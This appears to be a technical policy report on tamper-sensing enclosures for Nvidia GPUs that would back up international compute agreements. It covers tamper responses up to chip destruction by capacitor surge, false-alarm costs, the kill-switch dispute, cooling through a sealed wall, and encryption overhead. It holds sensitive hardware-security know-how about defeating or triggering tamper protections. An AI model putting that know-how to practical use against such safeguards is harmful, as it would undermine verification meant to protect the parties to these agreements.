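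The mildest response is to record the time and the sensor readings. A false alarm then does almost no harm, so the designer can set the threshold low enough to log even slight anomalies. An inspector can later compare the log with repair records and camera footage. An intruder who gets inside might alter the log, so the enclosure should immediately send the verifier a signed copy of each entry.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" message and that someone investigate whenever one fails to arrive. An intruder then couldn't hide tampering by cutting the network cable. Each message needs a signature and a sequence number so that the operator can't replay an old one. The enclosure must also erase the signing key when it detects an intrusion, or the intruder could keep sending signed messages. Network faults can also stop messages from arriving, so the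 verifier would have to allow some delay. Even if it waited a day, it would learn of a problem long before the end of a 56-day training run like DeepSeek's.

A stronger response is to erase secrets. The design described by Petrie and colleagues wipes all secret information from both the AI chip and the guarantee processor when tampering is detected, including the private key that signs claims. Deleting a short key is enough to make encrypted files unreadable. The weights in an H100's memory are harder to erase because they are not encrypted while the model runs. Overwriting all 80 gigabytes at the memory's full speed of 3,000 gigabytes per second takes at least 27 milliseconds, and the GPU has to be working to do it. Cutting the power is less reliable, since memory chips can hold data for a short time afterwards.

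The enclosure could also block the GPUs until an inspector has examined them, either by cutting their power or by having the guarantee processor stop passing data. Petrie and colleagues propose a similar block for GPUs that miss a regular firmware update, which might be due every three months. An honest operator would lose computing time but no hardware. Destroying the chip is the most severe response and is irreversible.

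| Response | Goal it serves | Cost of a false alarm | Limit on existing Nvidia GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the event | Evidence for a later inspection | Almost nothing | Stops nobody |
| Stop the "all OK" message | Prompt warning to the verifier | An investigation | A state can turn inspectors away |
| Erase keys and memory | Keeping weights and signing keys from a thief | Reloading data and issuing new keys | The GPU still works |
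| Block use until inspection | Enforcing rules while the enclosure is intact | Computing time until an inspector comes | An intruder can remove the block |
| Destroy the chip | Enforcing a promise against an overt adversary | Every GPU in the enclosure | Needs tests on each GPU model |

### Why erasing a key does not stop an existing GPU

Erasing a key stops a GPU only if the GPU needs that key to work. Nvidia's existing GPUs do not need a third party's key. They start once they have checked that Nvidia signed their firmware. If a retrofitted enclosure erases its own key, the operator can therefore take the GPU out, put it in an ordinary server and continue using it.

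The GPU also keeps the identity key that Nvidia fused into the die, which an added enclosure has no obvious way to erase. So the GPU can still produce valid Nvidia attestation reports after someone has opened the enclosure. A verifier would have to require signatures from both the GPU and the enclosure on every message. If the enclosure's signature is missing, the verifier can tell that the GPU is no longer protected, but it can't switch the GPU off.

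Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting something that the accelerator needs in order to run, such as its firmware or tuned settings. They doubt that this would stop a sophisticated adversary, which would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock all its devices. A rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. The problem is worse for GPUs already in use, because their operators have working copies of the firmware.

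Nvidia could help by updating its GPUs' firmware. According to Petrie and Aarne, new firmware might make existing accelerators require occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. Rollback protection, which makes a chip reject firmware with too low a version number, could keep operators from returning to the old version. If the enclosure held the key that authorizes the GPU, erasing that key when tampering is detected would eventually stop the GPU. But physical attacks can sometimes defeat the signature check that all this relies on, and Nvidia has publicly rejected built-in controls that would disable its GPUs.

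Another option is to replace the network card with one that contains the guarantee processor and encrypts all traffic to the rest of the cluster. Erasing that card's keys would cut the GPUs off from the cluster. This works against an operator who breaks the rules without touching the hardware, but one who has opened the enclosure can install an ordinary card instead. Without Nvidia's help, only physical destruction can keep an overt adversary from using the GPUs after opening the enclosure.

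### Disabling a chip permanently

Of the mechanisms that Petrie and Aarne describe, the best suited to a retrofit uses large capacitors, which store electric charge. They charge up during normal operation. When the sensors detect tampering, the capacitors discharge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage that it can't withstand. This takes fairly simple extra circuits and no change to the die. The energy *E* in a capacitor depends on its capacitance *C* and its voltage *V*:

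*E* = ½·*C*·*V*²

A 10-millifarad capacitor charged to 48 volts holds about 12 joules, which an H100 at full power uses in a sixtieth of a second. The damage would come from the voltage rather than the energy, because the die runs on only about one volt.

The surge has to reach the die. If it only burns out the power converters, a skilled technician may be able to replace them and use the GPU again. Testing this on 30 GPUs at $30,000 each would destroy up to $900,000 of hardware, and even if all 30 died, the surge could still fail on almost 10 percent of GPUs. That failure rate might be acceptable under a treaty, because an operator who broke open enclosures holding 10,000 GPUs would be left with about 1,000, fewer than half of the 2,048 that DeepSeek used. If the weights are also secret, the GPU has to erase its memory before the surge, because it can't do so afterward.

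Antifuses are tiny connections on the die that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A manufacturer could spread thousands or millions of them through a chip and design the chip to work only if they are in the right state. Tampering would trigger so many of them that the chip could never run again. Petrie and Aarne think this would be highly effective, but the antifuses have to be part of the chip's design, so this method can't be used on existing GPUs.

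They also mention nanothermite, which releases intense heat when a small electrical pulse ignites it, but call this approach more experimental. The material would sit on the chip's surface and destroy critical components. An existing GPU's heat sink also sits on that surface, so an installer would have to fit the material without blocking the flow of heat. Data centers and their insurers would presumably also object to having thousands of incendiary devices on site.

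### Reserve power and speed

The battery that keeps the sensors running during a power cut also has to power the response to tampering. Petrie and Aarne would allow the battery to be inside or outside the enclosure. An outside battery is easier to replace, but an intruder can disconnect it, so the enclosure would need enough energy stored inside to respond to the disconnection.

The battery also limits how long a server can stay unplugged. If the monitoring circuit uses 0.1 watts, a month takes 72 watt-hours, about as much as a laptop battery holds. If the enclosure did nothing when the battery ran low, an intruder could wait for it to run out. If it destroyed the GPUs while it still had the energy, a long customs delay could destroy a shipment. The choice is easier for an enclosure that only erases keys, because the operator would lose data but no hardware.

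The response also has to finish before an intruder reaches anything important. If a tool moves at speed *v* across a gap *g* between the wall and the nearest sensitive part, the requirement is

*t*(detect) + *t*(respond) < *g*/*v*

At 10 centimetres per second, a tool crosses a five-centimetre gap in half a second. A sensor that reacts within milliseconds leaves plenty of time to overwrite the memory. The radio system that Staat and colleagues tested takes up to 700 milliseconds per measurement, so it could be too slow, and a PUF would certainly be too slow. A wider gap or a hard inner layer would allow some more time.

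A fast response leaves little time to check whether the alarm is real. Waiting for three abnormal readings from the radio system could take about two seconds. Comparing different sensors is quicker, but requiring them to agree before responding would weaken security. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one part. This increases the number of false alarms. If there are three sensors and each gives one false alarm a year, the enclosure has three a year.

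Now suppose two of the three sensors have to agree within a minute. If each sensor gives *r* false alarms a year and the window is *τ* years, false alarms from two sensors coincide by chance about 6*r*²*τ* times a year, or once in 88,000 years in this example. But an intruder then has to defeat only two sensors instead of three. The calculation also assumes that the sensors err independently, but a failed cooling system would heat all of them at once. One compromise is to erase the keys after any single alarm and destroy the GPUs only if two sensors agree.

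### What false alarms cost

If an operator has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 eight-GPU enclosures, and each enclosure averages one false alarm every ten years, the fleet will have about 125 false alarms a year. If each false alarm destroys the eight GPUs in the enclosure, the operator will lose about 1,000 GPUs a year, or 10 percent of the fleet. At $30,000 per GPU, that is $30 million a year.

To hold the loss to 0.1 percent, or 10 GPUs, a year, the operator can have only 1.25 false alarms a year across the whole fleet, or one per 1,000 enclosure-years. Over five years it would still lose 0.5 percent of its GPUs, a quarter to a half of the 1–2 percent that Petrie and Aarne expect developers to accept for all the added hardware.

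If the false-alarm rate per enclosure stays the same, bigger enclosures don't change the average yearly loss, because the share of GPUs lost each year equals that rate. With 139 rack enclosures, the operator would have a false alarm about once every seven years but lose a $4 million rack each time. A rack's rate would probably be higher, though, because it has more sensors and more pipes that can move.

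Proving such a low rate would take about 3,000 enclosure-years without a false alarm, or 2.4 years with all 1,250 servers. That is ten times as long as it would take to prove a rate of one false alarm in 100 years. A tester could disconnect the destructive part during the trial. If the world's computing capacity kept growing at the latest rate, the GPUs installed worldwide when the trial began would make up only a tenth of that capacity by the end.

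False alarms do far less damage if they temporarily block the GPUs instead of destroying them. With one false alarm per enclosure every ten years and an inspector who arrives within a day, the operator loses 1,000 GPU-days a year out of 3.65 million, less than 0.03 percent. If the inspector takes two weeks, the loss is still only about 0.4 percent. Sensors that are reliable enough to trigger a temporary block may therefore raise far too many false alarms to trigger permanent destruction.

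These averages also apply only if false alarms come one at a time. An earthquake, a cooling failure or a software bug could set off every enclosure in the building and destroy $300 million of GPUs. A designer could make the enclosures shut the GPUs down instead of destroying them when many alarms come together, but an overt adversary might then cause a mass alarm on purpose.

### The dispute over kill switches

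A kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster of Illinois was preparing a bill to track exported AI chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. On 31 July that year, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track and remotely turn off the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, Fortune (2025) reported. The regulators' statement, which TRT World (2025) quoted, cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claimed that American experts had revealed that remote shutdown technology for Nvidia's chips was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

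Within a week, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which rejects any built-in means of disabling a GPU. It mainly argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with a government backdoor that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found basic flaws in the chip. Nvidia also objects that a kill switch takes control away from the owner, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It contrasts this with optional software such as "find my phone".

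The security argument is strong against a secret switch that works on every GPU in the world, but weaker against an enclosure that an operator has knowingly installed to back up a promise, because that operator has agreed to the control. A company that installs an enclosure because the law requires it has much less choice.

Nvidia is now making its location-checking software mandatory for some overseas cloud providers. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the Chip Security Act's anti-smuggling requirements. Neither the software mandate nor the reported assurance involves disabling a GPU.

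Congress has also kept the two issues separate. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) noted that the bill pending at the time required location checks but no kill switch. By March 2026 the act barred the required mechanisms from affecting how chips function, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version with more explicit wording in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It does not direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch", but it does not ban such a mechanism either.

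The same version lets the department require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence of tampering. An enclosure that keeps a log and sends "all OK" messages would suit this kind of reporting well. According to Infobae, Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence before they connect.

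Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and response circuits separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. If those circuits have no connection to the network, Nvidia's parking-brake objection doesn't apply to them, although a bug or a saboteur on site could still set them off. The objection does apply to the guarantee processor, because it can block any chip that misses an update, which lets anyone who can withhold the update stop the chip remotely.

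Petrie and colleagues would also make the design open source. Experts from any country could then search it for backdoors, and Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. These checks would largely rule out a hidden switch in the added hardware. They wouldn't have reassured the Chinese regulators, who were worried about the GPU itself, because Nvidia's design would stay secret.

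Petrie and Aarne also consider using guarantee processors from different manufacturers that check one another's results. They warn that a single compromised processor might then be able to sabotage the GPU. With three processors, the other two could outvote the compromised one.

The most important safeguard is that the guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough previously agreed parties had authorized it. If an update needs *k* of *n* signatures, at least *k* parties must agree to impose a new rule, and any *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block one. With five parties and three required signatures, it takes three to impose a rule and three to block it. Petrie and Aarne would allow updates that change how later updates are approved, so the parties would have to protect the voting rule itself to prevent three of the five from voting the other two out.

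Two rival states would probably both insist on signing every update. Neither could then impose a rule on the other, but either could block any update. If the chips stop without regular updates, either state could shut them down by refusing to sign. The states could agree that chips keep running under the old rules when no update arrives, but then a state that had found a flaw in the guarantee processor could refuse to sign the update that fixed it.

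## Removing the heat through a sealed wall

Nearly all the electricity a GPU uses turns into heat, which has to cross the enclosure wall as fast as the GPU produces it. Older secure modules produced so little heat that their designers could largely ignore this problem. The entire IBM 4758 card, for example, could draw at most 25 watts. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes the nShield Edge, a small device for guarding cryptographic keys, whose core is coated in epoxy resin. Epoxy conducts heat badly, but it can still be used on devices that don't produce much heat.

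### How much heat has to get out

According to Nvidia's datasheet, the H100 uses 300 to 350 watts as a PCIe card and up to 700 watts as an SXM module in HGX servers. Petrie and Aarne put the B200's power use at up to 1,200 watts.

The figure for Rubin is less certain. In June 2026, Nvidia assumed 1,800 watts per GPU in its performance projections. Tom's Hardware, citing an unofficial source, reported that Nvidia had raised the rating to 2,300 watts to stay ahead of a competing AMD chip. Both could be right, because Nvidia's GPUs have more than one power setting. MaxP is the highest, and MaxQ gives the most computing per watt.

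An enclosure designer needs to know the total power draw of everything inside the wall, including CPUs, switches and power converters. Nvidia gives a figure of 227 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at MaxP, or about 3.2 kilowatts for each of its 72 GPUs. The DGX Rubin NVL8, an eight-GPU server, uses about 24 kilowatts, or about 3 kilowatts per GPU.

| Hardware | Power per GPU | Total power | Cooling |
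|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 (8 GPUs) | 700 W | 10.2 kW | Air |
| GB200 NVL72 (72 GPUs) | 1,200 W | 86 kW for the GPUs alone | Liquid and air |
| DGX Rubin NVL8 (8 GPUs) | 1,800–2,300 W | About 24 kW | Liquid |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (72 GPUs) | 1,800–2,300 W | 227 kW | Liquid |

A completely sealed DGX H100 could lose heat only through its metal case. The case has a surface area of about 1.9 square metres, and still air removes roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree that the case is warmer than the room. To get rid of 10.2 kilowatts, the case would have to be more than 500 °C hotter than the room, so air or liquid has to carry the heat out.

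### A sensor between the die and the cold plate

Petrie and Aarne write that the wall can either sit between the chip and its cold plate or heat sink, or surround both. A wall under the cold plate needs no opening for coolant, because the heat passes through solid material. But this wall has to be very thin and conduct heat very well.

A layer in this position makes the die hotter by

Δ*T* = *P*·*L*/(*k*·*A*)

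where *P* is the power passing through the layer, *L* its thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Hopper H100 pictured, features 80GB HBM3 memory and impressive VRM* gives the area of the H100's die as 814 square millimetres, or 8.14 square centimetres. The table shows what various layers would add at 700 watts, using typical conductivities.

| Layer | Conductivity (W/m·K) | Thickness | Added temperature |
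|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic film, as thick as Immler and colleagues' cover | 0.2 | 0.25 mm | 1,075 °C |
| Plastic film | 0.2 | 0.1 mm | 430 °C |
| Very thin plastic film | 0.2 | 0.01 mm | 43 °C |
| Thermal paste | 5 | 0.025 mm | 4.3 °C |
| Aluminium nitride, a ceramic | 170 | 0.1 mm | 0.5 °C |
| Copper | 400 | 0.1 mm | 0.2 °C |

These figures are somewhat too high because part of the 700 watts comes from the memory and power converters and does not pass through the die. Even at half the power, 0.1 millimetres of plastic would add 215 °C, so an ordinary plastic sensor film can't be used there.

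The same film works around a coprocessor because the coprocessor produces less heat, which spreads over a larger area. If 25 watts pass evenly through a plastic cover 14 centimetres square and a quarter of a millimetre thick, the cover adds only 1.6 °C. A film on the outer wall of a GPU server would also work, as long as the coolant carries most of the heat out, so that little passes through the film.

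Copper conducts heat well enough, but a sensor can't be made of copper alone because the tracks of its mesh need insulation from one another and from the metal cold plate. Even a hundredth of a millimetre of plastic would impede the heat too much. A ceramic such as aluminium nitride insulates electrically and conducts heat well, so a designer could print the tracks on that. But the ceramic layer would need its own joint, and the ceramic and the thermal paste in the joint would together make the die about 5 °C hotter, with the paste causing most of the increase.

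That might be acceptable, but the ceramic would protect only the top of the chip, and an installer would have to take the cold plate off every GPU to fit it. For existing hardware, it is more practical to put the wall outside the cold plate or heat sink and let the coolant pass through the wall.

### How much air or water has to cross the wall

The flow *F* of coolant, in litres per second, depends on how much warmer it may get on its way through:

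*F* = *P*/(*C*·Δ*T*)

Here *C* is the heat that one litre absorbs for each degree of warming, about 4,190 joules for water and 1.2 for air at sea level. Eight H100s give off 5,600 watts. If the coolant may warm by 10 °C, removing that heat takes about 8 litres of water a minute, or about 28,000 litres of air.

*Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) reports that liquid coolants have up to 4 times the heat capacity of air and 20 to 100 times its thermal conductivity. The heat capacity figure must be by mass. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, and volume determines the size of the openings.

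The same formula roughly matches Nvidia's specifications for a whole air-cooled server. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* puts the maximum power of a DGX H100 at 10.2 kilowatts. If the air warms by 16 °C, the formula gives an airflow of about 530 litres per second. Nvidia's manual for the server lists 1,105 cubic feet per minute, or about 520 litres per second. The manual also lists a heat output equivalent to 11.3 kilowatts, which would warm the air by 18 °C at that airflow. Air that enters at the permitted maximum of 30 °C therefore leaves at 46 to 48 °C.

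The front of this server is about 48 by 36 centimetres. Even if the whole front were open, the air would have to pass through at 3 metres per second. Water flowing at one metre per second can cool the eight GPUs through a pipe 13 millimetres across, with another for the return. The air needs an opening at each end of the server with about 1,300 times the cross-sectional area of one pipe.

### Air through metal foam

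Petrie and Aarne's metal-coated foam would let air through these large openings but leave no straight path for a tool. Most H100 servers already use air cooling, so a builder could keep the existing heat sinks and fans.

The foam resists the airflow, so the fans use more power. If the foam at the front and back adds a total pressure drop of 100 pascals, about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, pushing 520 litres of air per second through it takes an extra 52 watts. Fans that are 30 percent efficient would use about 170 watts more electricity to do this, or 1.7 percent of the server's maximum power. The real figure depends on the foam's thickness and pore size. Folding the foam into pleats could reduce it by giving the air a larger area to pass through at lower speed, but the pleats take up space in front of or behind the server.

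Nvidia's airflow figure is for fans at 80 percent, so the fans can probably run faster. If their speed is proportional to that setting, running them at full speed would maintain the same airflow against at least 56 percent more resistance. They would use roughly one and a half to two times as much electricity and make more noise.

However, the reserve also covers fan failures. Cloudflare's *Thermal design supporting Gen 12 hardware* explains that the company requires its air-cooled servers to keep working when one of their four fans fails. If an enclosure uses up the reserve, a single broken fan could overheat the server, and someone would have to open the enclosure to replace the fan.

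If the fans can't compensate for the foam, less air flows through. Nvidia's altitude limits for the DGX H100 give a rough idea of the effect, because thin air also carries less heat. The maximum intake temperature is 30 °C near sea level, 25 °C above about 300 metres, and 20 °C above about 1,500 metres. At 1,500 metres, a litre of air has about 14 percent less mass than at sea level, so foam that reduced the airflow by 14 percent could lower the acceptable intake temperature by around 5 °C. This could be acceptable in a data center that supplies air at 22 °C, but one that supplies it at 28 °C would have to spend more on cooling.

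Dust would gradually clog the foam. An ordinary filter outside the enclosure would catch most of it, and staff could change the filter without touching anything the verifier had sealed.

Unlike the liquid designs, foam can't leak, but it exposes the sensors to strong airflow, fan vibration and air at almost 50 °C near the exhaust.

### Pipes through the wall

If the GPUs have cold plates, the wall can surround them and only the coolant pipes need to pass through. This suits servers that already use liquid cooling. To convert an air-cooled H100 server, an installer would have to replace the heat sinks with cold plates and bring coolant to the rack. The CPUs, memory and power converters would still need airflow unless they got cold plates too.

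Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting the pipe with a defensive layer that lets liquid through, similar to the foam in an air opening. A builder could also put bends in the pipe. Pumping liquid past these obstacles takes very little energy because the flow is so small. For the eight-GPU server, four right-angle bends would add a pressure drop of roughly 2,000 pascals. That is 20 times the pressure drop in the foam example, but pumping 8 litres a minute against it takes only about one watt of electricity.

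Debris could completely block a fine mesh in the pipe, and the GPUs would then overheat quickly. If the enclosure holds 10 litres of water and the flow stops, 5.6 kilowatts of heat will warm the water by about 8 °C a minute. The server would need a sensor that shuts down the GPUs if the flow stops, and staff should be able to clean the mesh from outside the enclosure.

Leaks are most likely at joints, so a builder can put the pipe couplings outside the wall, where staff can see and repair them, and use continuous pipe inside wherever possible. A leak inside might damage the GPUs or set off the tamper sensors, and because the water comes from a larger circuit, it could keep flowing until a valve closed.

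### A closed loop inside the enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's other liquid design keeps the coolant permanently inside the enclosure. Water circulates between the cold plates and a heat exchanger at the wall, where heat passes through thin metal into water from the building. No liquid crosses the metal, so the building's pipes never lead into the protected space.

Because heat has to cross the metal, the inner loop is warmer than the building's water. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists an exchanger that transfers 1,800 kilowatts at a difference of 4 °C, known as the approach temperature. If the building supplies water at 41 °C, the exchanger can send water to the GPUs at 45 °C. A smaller exchanger would have a larger approach temperature.

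Liquid-cooled data centers already have such an exchanger. In Nvidia's design, a coolant distribution unit transfers heat from the racks' coolant loop to a separate loop for the building. GIGABYTE's unit is meant for a group of eight racks with 576 GPUs, the same size as the example pod in MIRI's survey. If the enclosure surrounds the group and includes the distribution unit, the heat crosses the wall at an exchanger the operator needed anyway, so the enclosure adds no further temperature difference. An enclosure around a single rack would need an extra exchanger, which would add a difference of about 4 °C if it performs as well as GIGABYTE's.

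Pumps are the main drawback. They have to be inside the enclosure, and if they stop, so do all the GPUs they serve. GIGABYTE's unit has a spare pump, but this only postpones a repair. The loop may also lose some coolant over the years, so the enclosure should contain a reserve. On the other hand, an internal leak can release only the liquid in the loop, whereas a pipe connected to the building could flood the server.

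Builders could also immerse the whole server in a tank of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* calls this the most extreme cooling method. In the two-phase version, the liquid boils on the hot chips and condenses elsewhere, but regulation of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, has been an obstacle. Ordinary immersion avoids boiling, but both versions would require rebuilding existing servers, so neither is a quick retrofit.

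### Enclosing a liquid-cooled rack

Nvidia's newest racks have less need for openings. *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* says that a GB200 rack, from the Blackwell generation, is cooled by both liquid and air. If 10 kilowatts of its heat went into the air, the enclosure would need about as much airflow as a DGX H100. The builder could instead keep the air inside and circulate it past a small water-cooled radiator, which would need about 14 more litres of water a minute if the water warmed by 10 °C.

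Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says that the Rubin generation has no fans and that liquid cools every chip and networking component. A Vera Rubin NVL72 at full power needs about 325 litres of water a minute if the water warms by 10 °C. At a flow speed of two metres per second, this requires one pipe in and one pipe out, each about 6 centimetres across. The wall could in principle be solid except where these pipes, the power cables and the network fibres pass through it.

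These racks would also suit radio sensors better. A single running fan badly disrupted detection in Shaygan Tabar and colleagues' experiment. Nvidia says that Rubin's compute and switch trays have no fans, hoses or internal cables, so much less inside them can move.

A solid wall would still trap any heat the liquid doesn't carry away. If 1 percent of the rack's 227 kilowatts escaped into the air, the rack's 9.4 square metres of wall would have to be about 24 °C warmer than the room to shed it. This rack, too, would probably need a small radiator inside. The cooling water also enters at up to 45 °C, which is above the 35 °C limit of the IBM 4765's tamper-sensing foil. Existing sensors or batteries might not stay reliable for years in such a rack.

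The security standard by Thiergart and colleagues already calls for shielded rack enclosures that meet a US National Security Agency specification wherever systems handle the weights of protected models. Shielding blocks radio signals but doesn't detect intruders, so an enclosure builder could start from a shielded cabinet and add sensors.

A smaller commercial product shows that a self-contained cooling system can fit in part of a rack. Iceotope's *Closing the gap between AI security ambition and infrastructure reality* advertises a liquid-cooled cabinet for up to 24 Nvidia GPUs. The cabinet is about half the height of a normal rack and needs no water from the building. The company designed it for quiet operation in control rooms and doesn't present it as tamper-resistant. The description doesn't specify which GPUs it can cool, and 24 PCIe cards at 350 watts each would give off only half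 as much heat as 24 SXM modules.

| Design | Openings for coolant | Pressure or temperature cost | Leak risk | Fit with existing servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic sensor under the cold plate | None | About 5 °C on an H100 | No new risk | Poor: someone must take every GPU apart |
| Air through metal foam | About 1,700 cm² at each end of a DGX H100 | Higher fan power, or less airflow and hotter GPUs | None | Good for air-cooled H100 servers |
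| Pipes through the wall | Two of 13 mm for eight H100s | Very little pumping power | Could continue until a valve closes | Good where cold plates are already in place |
| Closed inner loop | None into the protected space | About 4 °C, or none if it uses the existing exchanger | Limited to the liquid inside | Moderate: needs room for pumps and an exchanger |
| Whole liquid-cooled rack | Two pipes of about 6 cm for Vera Rubin | Little, plus a radiator for stray heat | Depends on the loop | Good for Rubin; Blackwell racks also need air cooling |

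### From higher temperature to lower speed

A GPU that gets too hot reduces its power, usually by lowering its clock speed, to protect itself. This is called thermal throttling. If the chip is well below its temperature limit, a few extra degrees make little difference.

They can make some difference before that point. A hotter chip wastes more electricity as leakage current, which leaves less for computing when the GPU is at its power limit. Meta reported that throughput in its Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because higher midday temperatures affected how the GPUs adjusted their voltage and clock speed. This is the most relevant published measurement because it comes from a real training run, but Meta did not say how many degrees caused the change. Nobody appears to have measured the speed of a GPU inside a tamper-sensing enclosure.

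A simple model can show roughly what to expect. If the coolant arrives at temperature *T*(in) and the die may not exceed *T*(max), the GPU's power is at most

*P* = (*T*(max) − *T*(in))/*R*

where *R* is the number of degrees that the die warms for each watt. Suppose, for illustration, that an H100 has a limit of 85 °C and reaches 75 °C at 700 watts when the air comes in at 30 °C. The die is then 45 °C warmer than the air, so *R* is 0.064 °C per watt. The enclosure can raise the air temperature by 10 °C before the GPU has to throttle.

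How much speed the GPU then loses depends on whether its voltage can be lowered. A chip can usually run on a lower voltage at a lower clock speed, and if the two fall in proportion, power falls with the cube of the speed. An 11 percent cut in power therefore reduces the speed by only about 4 percent. If the voltage is already at its minimum, the speed falls by the full 11 percent. The table gives both ends of this range.

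| Extra temperature from the enclosure | Highest power | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 °C | 700 W | Little or none |
| 12 °C | 669 W | 1.5–4.4% |
| 15 °C | 622 W | 4–11% |
| 20 °C | 544 W | 8–22% |

The performance loss starts suddenly. In this example, the first 10 °C of temperature rise cause almost no slowdown, but less than 3 °C more slows the GPU by 2 percent, which would use up the typical allowance for all the added hardware. An enclosure might therefore pass a test in a cool room and fail on a hot afternoon or after a fan breaks. The hottest GPU matters most, because in large training runs the others regularly wait for the slowest one.

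Nvidia notes that training needs more power per GPU than inference (answering users' requests) and leaves less headroom. A GPU that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory may not reach its temperature limit, so a warm enclosure that suits an inference cluster could still slow a training cluster.

With liquid cooling, an operator can avoid the slowdown by supplying cooler water. If a rack needs water at 45 °C and an extra exchanger adds 4 °C, the building has to supply water at 41 °C. This costs little in a cool climate, where outside air can cool the water for most of the year. Nvidia gives Ireland as an example of a place that may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while a site in Arizona may need some for much of the year and chillers in the hottest conditions. In Arizona, the enclosure would add to the electricity bill and, on a site with a fixed power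 supply, leave less power for GPUs.

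## Carrying data and power through the wall, and adding up the slowdown

Enclosing GPUs doesn't slow their calculations as long as they stay cool enough not to throttle. Any other slowdown comes from how data crosses the wall. The enclosure may have to encrypt the links that leave it, pass data through a device that checks it, or route cables along a longer path.

Longer cables add the least delay. A signal in a cable travels about 20 centimetres per nanosecond, so an extra metre delays it by five nanoseconds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that a typical short message between B200 GPUs over NVLink took 3.7 microseconds without encryption and 14.5 microseconds with it. An extra metre of cable would add about 0.14 percent to the unencrypted time, whereas encryption added as much delay as about two kilometres of cable.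 The fastest copper links only work over short distances, though, so a long detour might require optical fibre or extra chips that refresh the signal.

### Estimating the cost of encryption

The amount of encryption depends on which links cross the wall. Petrie and Aarne estimate the work for each link of an H100. AES with a 256-bit key puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. The tag that reveals changes to the data takes about half as much work again, for a total of 75. If a link carries *B* bytes per second and the GPU can do *C* operations per second, encrypting the link takes a share of

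75·*B*/*C*

of the GPU's computing power. For the H100, *C* is 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers.

| Link | Traffic on an H100 | Estimated share | Walls that the link crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die to HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 11% | None, unless the wall separates the die from its memory |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% | Chip and board |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | Chip and board |

Petrie and Aarne's calculation for PCIe contains a misprint. It shows the memory bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes per second instead of 128 gigabytes per second, but the result of 0.5 percent is correct for the lower figure.

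These percentages are rough estimates of the power or board space an encryption engine would need compared with the GPU, not measurements of lost speed. A separate engine could work while the GPU computes. It could also do most of the AES calculation before the data arrives, because AES-GCM generates a stream of random-looking bits that doesn't depend on the message, then combines it with the message. The delay could therefore be close to zero. But if the GPU has to wait for the encryption, it can lose far more than 3 percent of its speed.

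NVLink has also become much faster since the H100. Supermicro's *Secure AI* gives 1,800 gigabytes per second for the B300, and WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives 3,600 for Rubin. An encryption engine for a board enclosure has to keep up with these increases, but a rack enclosure can leave NVLink unencrypted.

### Confidential computing on a single GPU

Researchers have timed confidential computing on real Nvidia GPUs, and their measurements are the best evidence of how much encryption slows a GPU in practice. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found that a language model on an H100 answered requests 4 to 8 percent more slowly in confidential mode. The loss shrank when the GPU handled more requests at once or received longer prompts. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found almost no loss on an H100 for the largest model it tested, Llama 3.1 with 70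 billion parameters. Losses were greater on the H200, a later Hopper GPU with faster memory, but *EnclaveX* (2026) found that they also shrank with bigger batches and longer prompts.

Bigger jobs lose less because much of the delay is a fixed cost for each command that the CPU sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured this cost by running the same work on the same B200 server with confidential mode on and off. A command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, so the extra time is roughly

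*t* = *n* × 12 microseconds

where *n* is the number of commands. In one test, a model needed about 185 commands to produce the next token for each of eight users. The formula predicts an extra 2.2 milliseconds. The step actually grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, an increase of 2.28. The cipher itself took up only 0.5 percent of the CPU's time, so faster encryption would hardly have helped.

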